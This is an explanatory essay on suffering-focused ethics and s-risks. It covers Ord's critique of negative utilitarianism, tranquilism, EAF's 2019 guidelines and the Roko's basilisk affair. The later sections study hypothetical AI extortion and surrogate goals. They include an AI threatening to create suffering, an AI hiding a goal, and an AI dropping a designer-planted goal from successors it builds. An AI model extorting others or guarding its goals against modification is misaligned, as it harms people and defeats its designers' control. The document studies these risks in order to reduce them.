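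Ord's main argument applies to all four versions. People accept some suffering for the sake of greater happiness, for example when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by their effect on a person's well-being. If suffering counts three times as much, the suffering counts as 15 and the happiness as 10, so it would be wrong to let them do it even though everyone would be better off.

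In a thought experiment from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a man walks barefoot over hot sand to swim in the sea and thinks the swim is worth the pain. Now suppose he controls a supercomputer that can create separate experiences, with 10 per cent of its resources going to painful moments on hot sand and 90 per cent to pleasant moments of swimming. The beings on the sand never get to swim, and it is much less obvious that he should run the program. The example suggests that the rate at which people trade pain for pleasure in their own lives may not be the right rate when one stranger suffers and another benefits. It doesn't address Ord's case, in which the people who suffer are the ones who benefit.

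Ord did accept a practical reason to focus on suffering. He thought relieving suffering is often a more effective way of doing good than promoting happiness, and that almost all classical utilitarians would agree. This could support work on s-risks without giving suffering special moral weight, but someone would have to show that such work is more effective.

### Would such a view endorse destroying the world?

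Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. The philosopher R. N. Smart replied in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world, since this would cause little suffering compared with what everyday life would otherwise bring. Popper answered that he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy. Ord repeats Smart's objection and adds that if the average life contains more bad than good, then murder is usually good for the victim, and the best health system is typically the one that saves the fewest lives.

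Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. It implies that killing everyone would be right if they were replaced with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater, even if the victims lived in a paradise without suffering. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than what negative utilitarianism implies, because killing to prevent something terrible, as in war or euthanasia, seems less wrong than killing to make room for happier beings.

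He also doubts that killing everyone is likely to be the best option in practice, even by negative utilitarian standards. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and pathogens would be extremely difficult to use for this purpose. An advanced AI might succeed, but it might then spread through space and create far more beings that suffer. Both kinds of utilitarian also have strong reasons to compromise with other people.

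Knutsson concludes that people who prefer traditional utilitarianism can't reject negative utilitarianism on these grounds alone, but people who think it wrong to kill everyone under either theory can reject both. The objection also has little force against suffering-focused views that include a rule against killing. *Building the Fortress*, an EA Forum defence of suffering-focused ethics, says that many people who hold such views also value positive goods and want to promote them. In an earlier reply, Knutsson complained that Ord had made strong claims without enough caveats or references to work that challenged them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* says that Ord's essay nevertheless seems to have been quite influential.

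### Four intuitions and tranquilism

FRI based its case on four intuitions and didn't expect every reader to share all of them. The first is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks readers to imagine a visitor who could either create a million happy beings on an empty planet or help a thousand miserable beings on another. Many people would help the thousand first.

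The second intuition is that nothing can make up for torture-level suffering. Readers imagine choosing between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect experience machine. Forty years is about 2,090 weeks, so refusing the torture and bliss suggests a very high N-ratio. But some people would accept, and others might refuse because they didn't want to leave their families for a machine.

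Reducing Suffering's *Is My Suffering Focus a Bias?* discusses an objection similar to Shulman's point about pleasure in digital minds. Tomasik's strongest reason for focusing on suffering is that nothing good seems to compare with extreme suffering, but this feeling could be a product of human biology.

The third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. In one thought experiment, a thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes. Pressing a button to release a gas that would make them euphoric until then seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would be terrible. The fourth intuition is that good things have diminishing returns but extreme suffering doesn't. Most people would rather have ten billion perfectly happy people than a population a billion times larger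 whose members have decent lives with some strong suffering. The first intuition might explain some of these preferences, but the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it explains all of them, because many people would welcome doubling the smaller population if life in it stayed perfect.

*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) turned the third intuition into a theory of well-being, which holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving to change it. A craving is a consciously felt need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's urge for a cigarette or the wish for a headache to end. On this view, pleasure is useful because it drives cravings away, but someone already content gains nothing from more of it. Gloor cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain without being bothered by it. If there is no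 moral reason to prevent such pain, then perhaps ordinary pain is bad because of the craving for it to stop.

Ord's utopia of muzak and potatoes directly challenges tranquilism. Gloor replies that although most people prefer pizza, someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes who wants nothing else has, at that moment, nothing to complain about. He thinks the greatest moments in life, such as holding one's newborn child, seem far better than contentment largely because of what they mean for a person's goals. Tranquilism evaluates only experiences, so he can allow that achieving those goals also matters. As a result, tranquilism can't justify putting suffering first on its own. It implies that creating happy beings is never valuable in itself, but a person's goals might still include a flourishing civilization.

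Gloor had been working on these ideas with Adriano Mannino since 2011, and the ideas were already circulating among Tomasik's acquaintances. In the 2013 LessWrong exchange, one acquaintance reported that Tomasik had found it convincing that orgasm, meditative tranquillity, "perfectly subjectively fine muzak" and unconsciousness were all equally good. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) places tranquilism in a wider family of views, including Buddhist and Epicurean ones, that reject the idea that well-being is good minus bad.

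Kious (2025), in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, considers a different view, that suffering is distress at a threat to something a person cares about. If so, some of what seems bad about suffering may be the threatened loss, which a drug that removed the distress would not prevent.

### What surveys found

To find out how effective altruists weigh good against bad, Althaus proposed asking a few hundred of them about thirty ethical dilemmas. In one, a new world would contain 100 people in extreme suffering and X people in a utopia, and respondents would give the smallest X for which they would create it. If people who gave high numbers in some dilemmas also did so in the others, that would support the idea of a general N-ratio. The results could also help people with different values find compromises.

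The project received funding in 2018, but its results don't seem to have been published, so the distribution of effective altruists' N-ratios remains unknown. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 members of the general public, who on average gave suffering more weight than happiness. This result supports a mild suffering focus, but a weight slightly above 1 would still leave the future good on Tomasik's forecast.

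The study counts against FRI's first intuition. Participants thought that creating a happy person was good, and about as good as creating an equally unhappy person was bad. A reviewer had only weak confidence in this result, because people's answers may depend on which populations they have to choose between. Someone might welcome an extra happy person when considering that case alone, and still help the thousand miserable beings before creating the million happy ones.

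### Johnson on consciousness

Mike Johnson's critique of FRI casts doubt on whether the forecast is the factual half of the test, as it has seemed so far. According to Timelines, Johnson published the critique on the EA Forum on 20 July 2017 and argued against Type-A materialism, FRI's view of consciousness. Type-A materialism holds that once science has explained everything a brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain.

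If that view is right, whether a simple program suffers may depend partly on what people choose to call suffering. Two people could then agree about every program an AI will run and still disagree about how much suffering the future contains. Their E-ratios would differ because they made different judgements about which minds to care about.

Writers at FRI accepted some of this, as Althaus's doubts about objective units show. They also had a reply to uncertainty about machine minds. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that even a 5 per cent credence that simulated minds are sentient matters a lot, because there could be so many of them. This argument works if there is a fact to be uncertain about, but if the question is partly one of definition, someone who doesn't count simple programs as suffering hasn't overlooked a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

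### From values to priorities

Gloor's essay is FRI's most detailed attempt to work out what follows for people who put suffering first. He calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. By his estimate, a view qualifies if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Below that ratio, the right priority is less clear. One reader found the category confusing because it covered so many different views. The category depends on forecasts as well as values, so a pessimist with a fairly moderate moral view can be downside-focused.

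In Gloor's main example, there is a 10 per cent chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10 per cent chance that space settlement leads to astronomical suffering. Suppose the first future contains one unit of suffering and the second contains a million. Turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units of suffering in expectation, while lowering the chance of the second future by one percentage point would prevent 10,000. Someone focused on suffering should therefore work to prevent the worst futures and leave creating utopias to others.

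Gloor also concludes that preventing extinction from causes other than AI is unlikely to be a good use of a downside-focused altruist's effort. He gives an 80 to 93 per cent chance that a catastrophe caused by pathogens or nuclear war would only delay space settlement. He estimates that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement, and the risks it brings, 10 to 20 per cent more likely. Preventing them might also lower those risks by making society more stable, but he tentatively judges that this doesn't fully compensate for the increase. He nevertheless tells downside-focused altruists not to increase extinction risk, because other people care about survival and cooperation benefits everyone.

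The two sides come closest to agreeing about AI. Alignment work could prevent a misaligned AI from running suffering subroutines, but it could also produce near misses. Gloor expects the overall effect to be neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them.

### Agreement that it matters, disagreement about what comes first

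Advocates have since argued that most value systems oppose astronomical suffering, which might seem to make the ethical dispute unimportant. Althaus supported the claim about value systems by saying that there were probably many more possible futures that 99.5 per cent of people would consider extremely bad than ones that 99.5 per cent would consider extremely good.

People can agree that something is bad and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. Suppose a future is very likely to happen and contains 50 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Someone with an N-ratio of 1 values it at 49. For that person, halving the suffering is worth 0.5, and making this future one percentage point more likely is worth about the same, 0.49. Someone with an N-ratio of 1,000 values the same future at −950. For them, halving the suffering is worth 500, while making the future one point more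 likely does 9.5 units of harm. Both want less suffering, but they disagree about how urgent it is to reduce it and whether survival is good.

The priority therefore still depends on values, although the broad agreement gives people with ordinary values a reason to support precautions that take few resources. For these people, whether s-risks should come first depends on how much an extra researcher could achieve. Christiano guessed in 2017 that the available interventions were about a tenth as effective as those against extinction.

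MacAskill's *Better Futures* comes closer to common ground by treating work to improve the future as a complement to avoiding catastrophes such as extinction. His proposals include work on AI rights and space governance, which could also reduce suffering. But he makes the case in terms of flourishing, and someone trying to make the best futures more likely may choose different projects from someone trying to make the worst ones less likely.

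A more recent challenge comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's own staff. The Center's *Research* page lists *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé. The paper argues that people who judge actions by all their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which action is best, because distant effects are so hard to assess. One remedy it develops is to set aside the beneficiaries for whom it is unclear which option would be better, and choose what is best for the rest. The paper concludes that this favours helping in the near term over trying to influence the distant future. If this is right, even someone who cares only about suffering may have reason to put present suffering ahead of s-risks.

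In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding responds to the same uncertainty by focusing on character. He argues that if nobody can tell which actions reduce the most suffering in the long run, people lose their usual excuses for neglecting moral excellence in how they live.

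## Why was some of the discussion deleted, softened or kept private?

People in the debate have held material back because they worried about how readers might act on it. A reader might become convinced that the future will hold more misery than joy and try to stop it by force, or might learn which threats work best on altruists and make one. Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post in 2010, effective altruist organizations agreed on advice for writers in 2019, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still keeps much of its strategic research private.

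### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people for failing to help bring it about. He meant the kind of AI that Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had proposed, which would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Such an AI could prevent enormous harm, and the earlier it existed, the more it could prevent. Roko argued that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about existential risks and given less than their whole disposable income to reducing them, since people who foresaw this would give more. The AI would have most reason to target those who had thought about the argument, so reading it supposedly put a person in danger. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

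The punishment is odd because it would come long after anyone could still donate. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki entry, explains the reasoning with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 10 dollars each if both cooperate and 1 dollar each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 15 dollars and leaves the other with nothing. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, a player should defect even against an exact copy of herself, because her choice can't cause the copy's. Both copies then get 1 dollar. Under a theory that Yudkowsky devised, she should cooperate because the copies will choose alike, and both get 10. This reasoning doesn't require either player to influence the other, so it might also apply to agents living at different times. Suppose Alice knows the exact program of Bob, an AI that doesn't exist yet, and under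 that program he will treat her well if she left him money and badly if she didn't. She then seems to have a reason to pay him now.

Other users promptly rejected Roko's argument. Once Bob exists, hurting Alice uses up resources and can't change what she did, so he would rather make her believe the threat and then not carry it out. Alice would also need to know Bob in far more detail than anyone knows a future AI. If she has a firm policy of ignoring blackmail, Bob gains nothing by trying it. Roko himself wanted people to avoid building this kind of AI. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, a commenter told him that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates, and Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

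Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want other readers to have them too. He also wrote that a distant blackmailer could have a motive to follow through only if someone thought about it in enough detail, though he doubted that anybody knew enough to do this. Years later he explained on Reddit that Roko's own version had been obviously wrong, but that he had considered the whole class of similar ideas potentially dangerous. He had been shocked that someone who thought he had discovered a harmful idea would immediately post it online. By then the affair had become an embarrassment, so this account may make his reasoning in 2010 seem clearer than it was, but it is consistent with what he wrote at the time.

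The ban drew attention to the idea it was meant to suppress. For several years the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, an outside website whose editors thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's project. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* ran an article about the "most terrifying thought experiment of all time", and the ban made it hard for LessWrong users to correct the story on their own site. The post on misconceptions announced that the ban was no longer in effect. That post was written after the *Slate* article, which it quotes, and no later than December 2016, when someone linked to it, so the ban lasted at most six and a half years.

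The affair's effect on the discussion of suffering risks is less clear. In the 2017 LessWrong discussion, the user komponisto cited the affair as evidence that the site had long known about such risks. Kaj Sotala remembered people either refusing to discuss it again or complaining endlessly about how Yudkowsky had handled it. He had never seen anyone conclude that such outcomes deserved a separate investigation. His recollection is the best evidence that the affair made people avoid the wider topic, but he was describing reactions to a single incident seven years earlier. LessWrong users did discuss outcomes worse than extinction in August 2012, so the subject was never completely off limits.

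A commenter on the later post pointed out that judging censorship by cases like this one is misleading, because successful censorship goes unnoticed. He gave the example of a bot on Reddit's technology forum that removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion is famous partly because he drew so much attention to it. If the affair made someone abandon a half-written post about torture by AI, there would be no record of it.

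### The guidelines of 2019

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) tried persuasion instead. Brian Tomasik had feared for years that suffering reducers would become a hated group, and in March 2019 the same worry led Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges, who ran EAF, to write guidelines with David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer et al., 2019) was for anyone writing about suffering-focused ethics or s-risks, on personal blogs and social media as well as in books and scholarly publications.

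Vollmer and colleagues worried most about people who hold three beliefs at once: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should maximize expected value by their own judgment whatever everyone else thinks, and that they should act on their ideas literally and in unconventional ways. The foundation already discouraged the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so it asked for less advocacy of the first.

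Suppose a thousand people read an essay, and one in ten comes to hold each of the three beliefs, independently of the others. On average, one reader will hold all three. Halving the share who accept any one belief halves the expected number of dangerous readers, so this arithmetic gives no special reason to discourage pessimism rather than either of the other two. Pessimism about the future might also be correct, and if people argue for it less, it becomes harder to find out.

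Writers were advised to imagine their least sophisticated reader, ask whether that person might come away wanting to cause extinction, and use graphic descriptions of suffering only where the main point needed them. They could also circulate risky material privately as Google documents or PDFs. According to the same guidance, EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way.

Vollmer and colleagues also wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. In their view, the best case for working on s-risks therefore rests on strong moral assumptions or on how few people do this work. They cited no survey of what these researchers expect, and Tomasik's 2012 forecast had been gloomier.

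A companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019), asked people who wrote about extinction to take more account of suffering-focused readers. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a priority. Nick Beckstead was a philosopher and a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Endorsers of the guidelines included Open Philanthropy, the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman.

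| | Advice to suffering-focused writers | Advice to writers on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, without discussing how bad the future could be overall | Acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering |
| Moral disagreement | Include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
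| Reading | Consider citing Beckstead's dissertation and work by Shulman, Bostrom and MacAskill | Read four articles on s-risks, and consider citing Tomasik on being nice to other value systems |
| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

This was close to the bargain that Tomasik had recommended since 2013 and Paul Christiano had welcomed on LessWrong in 2017. Both documents also contained nearly the same passage condemning severe violence in the name of doing good. One of Beckstead's examples was robbing a bank at gunpoint to donate the money. Vollmer and colleagues said they knew of no case of wrongful aggression, so the passage was a precaution.

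In return, Vollmer and colleagues expected the foundation to get joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to talent and large donors. Some of these benefits came quickly. In May 2019 the foundation ran a workshop on preventing the worst outcomes from AI for 21 researchers, including people from DeepMind and OpenAI. Torges later said that Beckstead had invited some of them.

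### Did money shape what people said?

The guidelines first circulated privately. They became widely known through Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who was then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. Torges sent him both documents on 18 July 2019. That month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF a $1 million grant, and Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. Knutsson objected to the guidelines, asked FRI to take him off its website, and published his criticism on 16 October.

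Knutsson wondered whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He reported being told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He understood them to be binding on anyone EAF employed or funded. He said he didn't think anyone at EAF was malicious, and that he lacked conclusive evidence for everything he described.

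Knutsson's examples show people at EAF trying to influence what others wrote. Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. Vollmer told Knutsson he had spoken with someone who was about to post on the EA Forum about a related argument, and said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The post went up and quoted Knutsson's paper. Torges also contacted a professor whose seminar defended the view that extinction might be good overall, but Knutsson didn't know what Torges said. These cases show that EAF's managers were willing to approach academics about work unrelated to EAF's own publications, though none shows a text being withdrawn.

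Knutsson didn't believe fear of violence fully explained the guidelines. He had argued elsewhere that traditional utilitarianism can justify killing everyone too, and some of those who endorsed Beckstead's text favoured views of that kind, so someone worried about dangerous ideas should also worry about those. Beckstead did warn existential-risk writers against naive consequentialism and suggested they refer to articles on moral uncertainty and the danger of acting alone. But EAF asked its side to say less often that the future could be bad, and Beckstead made no similar request about saying that it could be enormously valuable.

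The people Knutsson questioned told him very little. He asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and by his summary, it replied that it had nothing to add beyond its grant page. Torges first said he couldn't share more information and then, according to Knutsson, that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with him on the issue. Beckstead had not answered by the end of January 2020. Their reticence could mean there was a secret condition, or just that they were reluctant to discuss grants with a hostile critic.

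Readers on the EA Forum were mostly unsympathetic. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford called the essay "a trumped up and petty drama piece" and said it was reasonable to ask people not to encourage the end of the world. He also objected that Knutsson had published without giving the people he accused a chance to respond. Knutsson's reasons were that he lacked time, was concerned for his own safety, and doubted he could take their answers at face value. An anonymous user defended him, mainly on other charges in the essay.

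EAF gave its own account on 23 December, ten weeks after Knutsson's essay appeared, when Vollmer posted *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* on the EA Forum. He confirmed that EAF had worked with Beckstead on the guidelines. He expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned Open Philanthropy's grant as part of this. He listed among the year's mistakes that EAF had not sought feedback systematically enough and had not published the full text of the guidelines sooner. He now made that text public. It dates the decision to publish to December 2020, presumably a slip for 2019.

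EAF openly connected the guidelines with funding, but nobody has shown that the grant depended on them. The money may have strengthened or hastened the policy, but EAF had been moving this way before the grant. Vollmer described four years of effort to bring people focused on s-risks closer to people focused on extinction, during which EAF cut back on public moral advocacy in response to their feedback. Tomasik's essays on cooperation are older still.

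One commenter on Vollmer's post thought the trade looked one-sided, because people with ordinary values already regard astronomical suffering as terrible and give up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. Vollmer answered that both documents called for attention to moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that most people he consulted approved. He promised to review the arrangement after a year. The commenter conceded that it might be fair, but suggested that a second organization could promote suffering-focused views while EAF concentrated on s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering, founded in 2020, fits that description, though people had already discussed such an organization.

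### Research that stays private

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now publishes its yearly budgets and names its main institutional funders on its transparency page, but it is less open about the reasoning behind its strategy. Its 2025 review says that CLR developed frameworks for deciding when and how to intervene against s-risks, and that much of this research "remains non-public". A footnote explains that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, so staff need ways to judge whether an intervention would reduce s-risks or make them worse. The footnote does not explain why CLR keeps the research private.

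The usual reasons for restraint may explain why some of the discussion was restricted. Much of CLR's work concerns threats between powerful AI systems, and an analysis of which threats succeed, or how a safeguard could fail, might help a blackmailer as much as a defender. Yudkowsky's fear that thinking about blackmail invites it is an extreme version of this concern. Technical work on bargaining is less likely than forecasts of a terrible future to move readers to violence. Candid strategy papers could also strain CLR's relations with the AI companies it hopes will adopt its proposals.

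Some material stays private for more ordinary reasons. In 2019 EAF circulated nine internal articles and working papers among workshop participants. Vollmer admitted that EAF had missed its goals for written output, though he was satisfied with the drafts. Preparing a draft for publication takes time that a small staff may prefer to spend on the next question. CLR has released shorter versions of older internal work, including a memo on what makes an intervention robust and material from an "overseer's manual" for avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other).

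The most serious drawback of keeping discussion private is the loss of criticism. When LessWrong readers debated s-risks in 2017, Christiano found a mistake in a popular argument that compared them with extinction, and anyone could check his reasoning. An error in a private framework can survive until someone in a small circle notices it, and that circle may share the assumption that caused it. Workshops help, because EAF invited outside researchers, but the hosts still decide whom to invite. *Democratising Risk*, an EA Forum post about how the movement treats critics, asked effective altruists to "stop classifying everything as info hazards", meaning information too harmful to spread.

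Secrecy might also slow the field's growth, since newcomers can't build on papers they haven't seen. The evidence for this is weak. CLR received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship, though it hired only four fellows. The fellowship may also give newcomers access to private work.

### Gaps in the record

The guidelines make silence after 2019 hard to interpret. If fewer public essays in the following years argued that the future will be bad, writers might have become more hopeful, moved on to practical research, or kept their pessimism to private documents, as EAF had suggested. Counting essays can't separate these explanations, and the writers themselves might struggle to say which applied to them. Citations are also hard to interpret, since a reference to Shulman's essay on pleasure and pain may mean that a writer found it persuasive, or only that it was on the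 recommended list.

The wording of the guidelines also changed. Knutsson no longer had access to the version he read in July 2019, and EAF declined to share it with him. He thought the September text might be milder because of his criticism. Its summary tells writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks instead of saying how the future could be bad, while a version later quoted on the EA Forum only asks them to "consider discussing" such things. Without the July text, outsiders can't tell how strong the request was when Open Philanthropy approved the grant.

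Emails between EAF and Open Philanthropy could show whether the grant depended on the guidelines, and drafts with comments could show which passages Beckstead influenced. CLR's internal papers might show which interventions its staff considered and rejected, and whether forum arguments influenced those decisions. These documents have not been released, and CLR's published agendas describe what it chose to work on but omit many of the alternatives it turned down.

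## Why did research turn to conflict between AI systems, and then to language models?

In Brian Tomasik's essays on compromise, people who failed to agree would struggle for control of the future, and one side would win. From 2016 on, researchers at FRI studied a worse bargaining failure, in which one AI system threatens to do something terrible, another refuses to give in, and the first carries out its threat.

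The first system would threaten to do whatever its victim most wanted to prevent, which could be causing suffering on a vast scale. In 2017 Paul Christiano also saw protection against extortion as the best direct way to reduce s-risks. Taylor writes in *Measurement Research Agenda* that CLR is mainly concerned with "the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced agentic AI systems".

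The subject also suited a small group whose moral views few people shared. Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off, so a method for avoiding that outcome can appeal to everyone, whatever their values.

### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose an AI manages a company's property, including a warehouse worth 100. A threatener demands 30 and says she will burn the warehouse down if she doesn't get it. The AI may refuse, even though 30 is less than 100, because it doubts she will do it or doesn't want to encourage other threateners. If it pays 80 per cent of the time, and she carries out the threat whenever it refuses, the company's expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100, or 44.

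Now suppose that before any threat arrives, the company gives the AI an additional goal that the company doesn't care about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The AI treats such a sphere as a loss of 100, as bad as losing the warehouse. The threatener can now demand 30 and threaten to make a sphere. The AI responds as it would have to the original threat, so it still pays 80 per cent of the time. When it refuses, she makes the sphere, and the company loses nothing.

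| | Threat to burn the warehouse | Threat to make a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss if the AI pays | 30 | 30 |
| Company's loss if the AI refuses | 100 | 0 |
| Company's expected loss | 44 | 24 |
| Threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | 5 | 4 |
| Threatener's expected gain | 23 | 23.2 |

The threatener switches to the sphere because it is slightly cheaper for her. The company still expects to lose 24 to extortion. Surrogate goals only remove the worst outcome, and Baumann says they don't solve the problem of these losses.

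### What has to go right

A surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the AI's ordinary work. Platinum spheres of that size hardly ever occur, so the AI would rarely use any resources to prevent them. Baumann would prefer a goal that switches on only in response to a threat, but the AI would then have to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which he considers quite difficult.

The surrogate also has to be separate from the original goal. If someone who fears for her life adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a death threat targets both goals. Even with separate goals, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes might threaten the warehouse and the sphere together. Baumann suggests making the AI more averse to larger spheres, so that a threatener always has a harmless way to make a threat bigger.

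Threateners must believe that the AI really has the surrogate goal. But once the AI has that goal, it has a reason to hide it, since nobody will threaten it with spheres if they think it doesn't mind spheres. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or building the AI with the surrogate goal from the start.

He also wants the change to leave extortion about as profitable as before. If it made extortion less profitable, threateners might target the warehouse to punish the company for adopting it. If it made extortion more profitable, there would be more of it. The number of people involved also matters, because a threat to kill Alice pressures her relatives too, and they don't care about her sphere. Someone who wants to extort the whole family may therefore go back to threatening her life.

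Private information is one of two main obstacles that Baumann names in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose the threatener has an accomplice inside the warehouse, so that burning it would cost her 2 instead of 5. She then expects to gain 23.6 by threatening the warehouse and only 23.2 by threatening to make a sphere, so the surrogate goal gives no protection. If the AI gave in to sphere threats 82 per cent of the time, her expected gain from them would rise to about 23.9 and she would switch back to them. The company's expected loss would rise from 24 to 24.6, still far below 44. But the company doesn't know about the accomplice, so it has to guess how often the AI should give in, and giving in often encourages more extortion.

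The other obstacle is that people usually infer an agent's values from what it does. An AI that guards the warehouse every night and never does anything about platinum spheres will seem to care only about the warehouse. It could prove its sincerity by spending money to prevent spheres, but that is the interference the company wanted to avoid. Baumann hopes that developers will find ways to make an AI's goals visible to others, so that it doesn't have to prove them by acting on them.

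### Who had the idea first?

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while he was at the organization. Baumann published the first blog post about them in 2017 and coined the term. He supports this account in his acknowledgements, where he writes that Oesterheld first brought up the idea in a conversation with him.

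Eliezer Yudkowsky independently developed a similar idea. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He worried that a small error could turn an AI with a complete description of human values into one that minimized them. An extortionist's victim with such a description would also know exactly which outcome to fear most.

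Yudkowsky considered making the AI also dread any piece of paper bearing a particular string of characters. If a cosmic ray then reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with this paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would also threaten to make the paper. But he concluded that the idea wouldn't work. The AI would realize that its dread was the only reason anyone would make the paper, so it would leave the dread out of any successor it built.

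Baumann answered that the AI could also be made to value keeping its modified goals, though he admitted it wasn't clear how. He thought the problem wouldn't arise for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best overall policy in advance. Such an agent could adopt a policy of taking sphere threats seriously without changing its goals.

The Center on Long-Term Risk originally wrote on its page that Yudkowsky "proposed" a similar idea, but has since changed this to "independently considered". The new wording is fairer, because he rejected the idea. He preferred never to give an early AI a full description of human values, so that it couldn't work out which outcomes people consider worse than death. That advice is hard to follow with language models, which learn a great deal about what people dread from their training text.

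### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld later developed the idea into a more general theory with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. In their model, players delegate a game to representatives. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the default instructions would, however the representatives choose to play.

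The main example in Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert with oil under it. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and whether to send an army or just its leader. The payoffs when both countries choose the same kind of delegation are:

| | Both demand the desert | Only one demands it | Neither demands it |
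|---|---|---|---|
| Both send armies | −5 each (war) | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Both send only leaders | 1 each | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 1 each |

A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both commissions will raise armies, and there may be a war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were worth −5. The commissions then face the same choice with the same apparent payoffs, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, the countries get 1 each instead of −5, and all other outcomes stay the same.

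Each country gains 6 whenever there would have been a war. If the chance of war was 10 per cent, the average gain is 0.6, but the countries don't have to agree on the chance, or on who would have won the desert. The commissions must treat a clash as if it were worth −5. If they used the true value of 1, each would do best by always demanding the desert, and both countries would always get 1. A country that expected to win the desert by default, and so to get 2, would refuse that deal.

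The instructions have to be conditional, because a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion. Each country orders its commission to follow the new rules if the other commission has matching orders, and otherwise to send an army and demand the desert. The result also depends on assuming that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is less secure than it looks, because a commissioner who knows that a clash would be harmless might find it hard to act as if it meant war.

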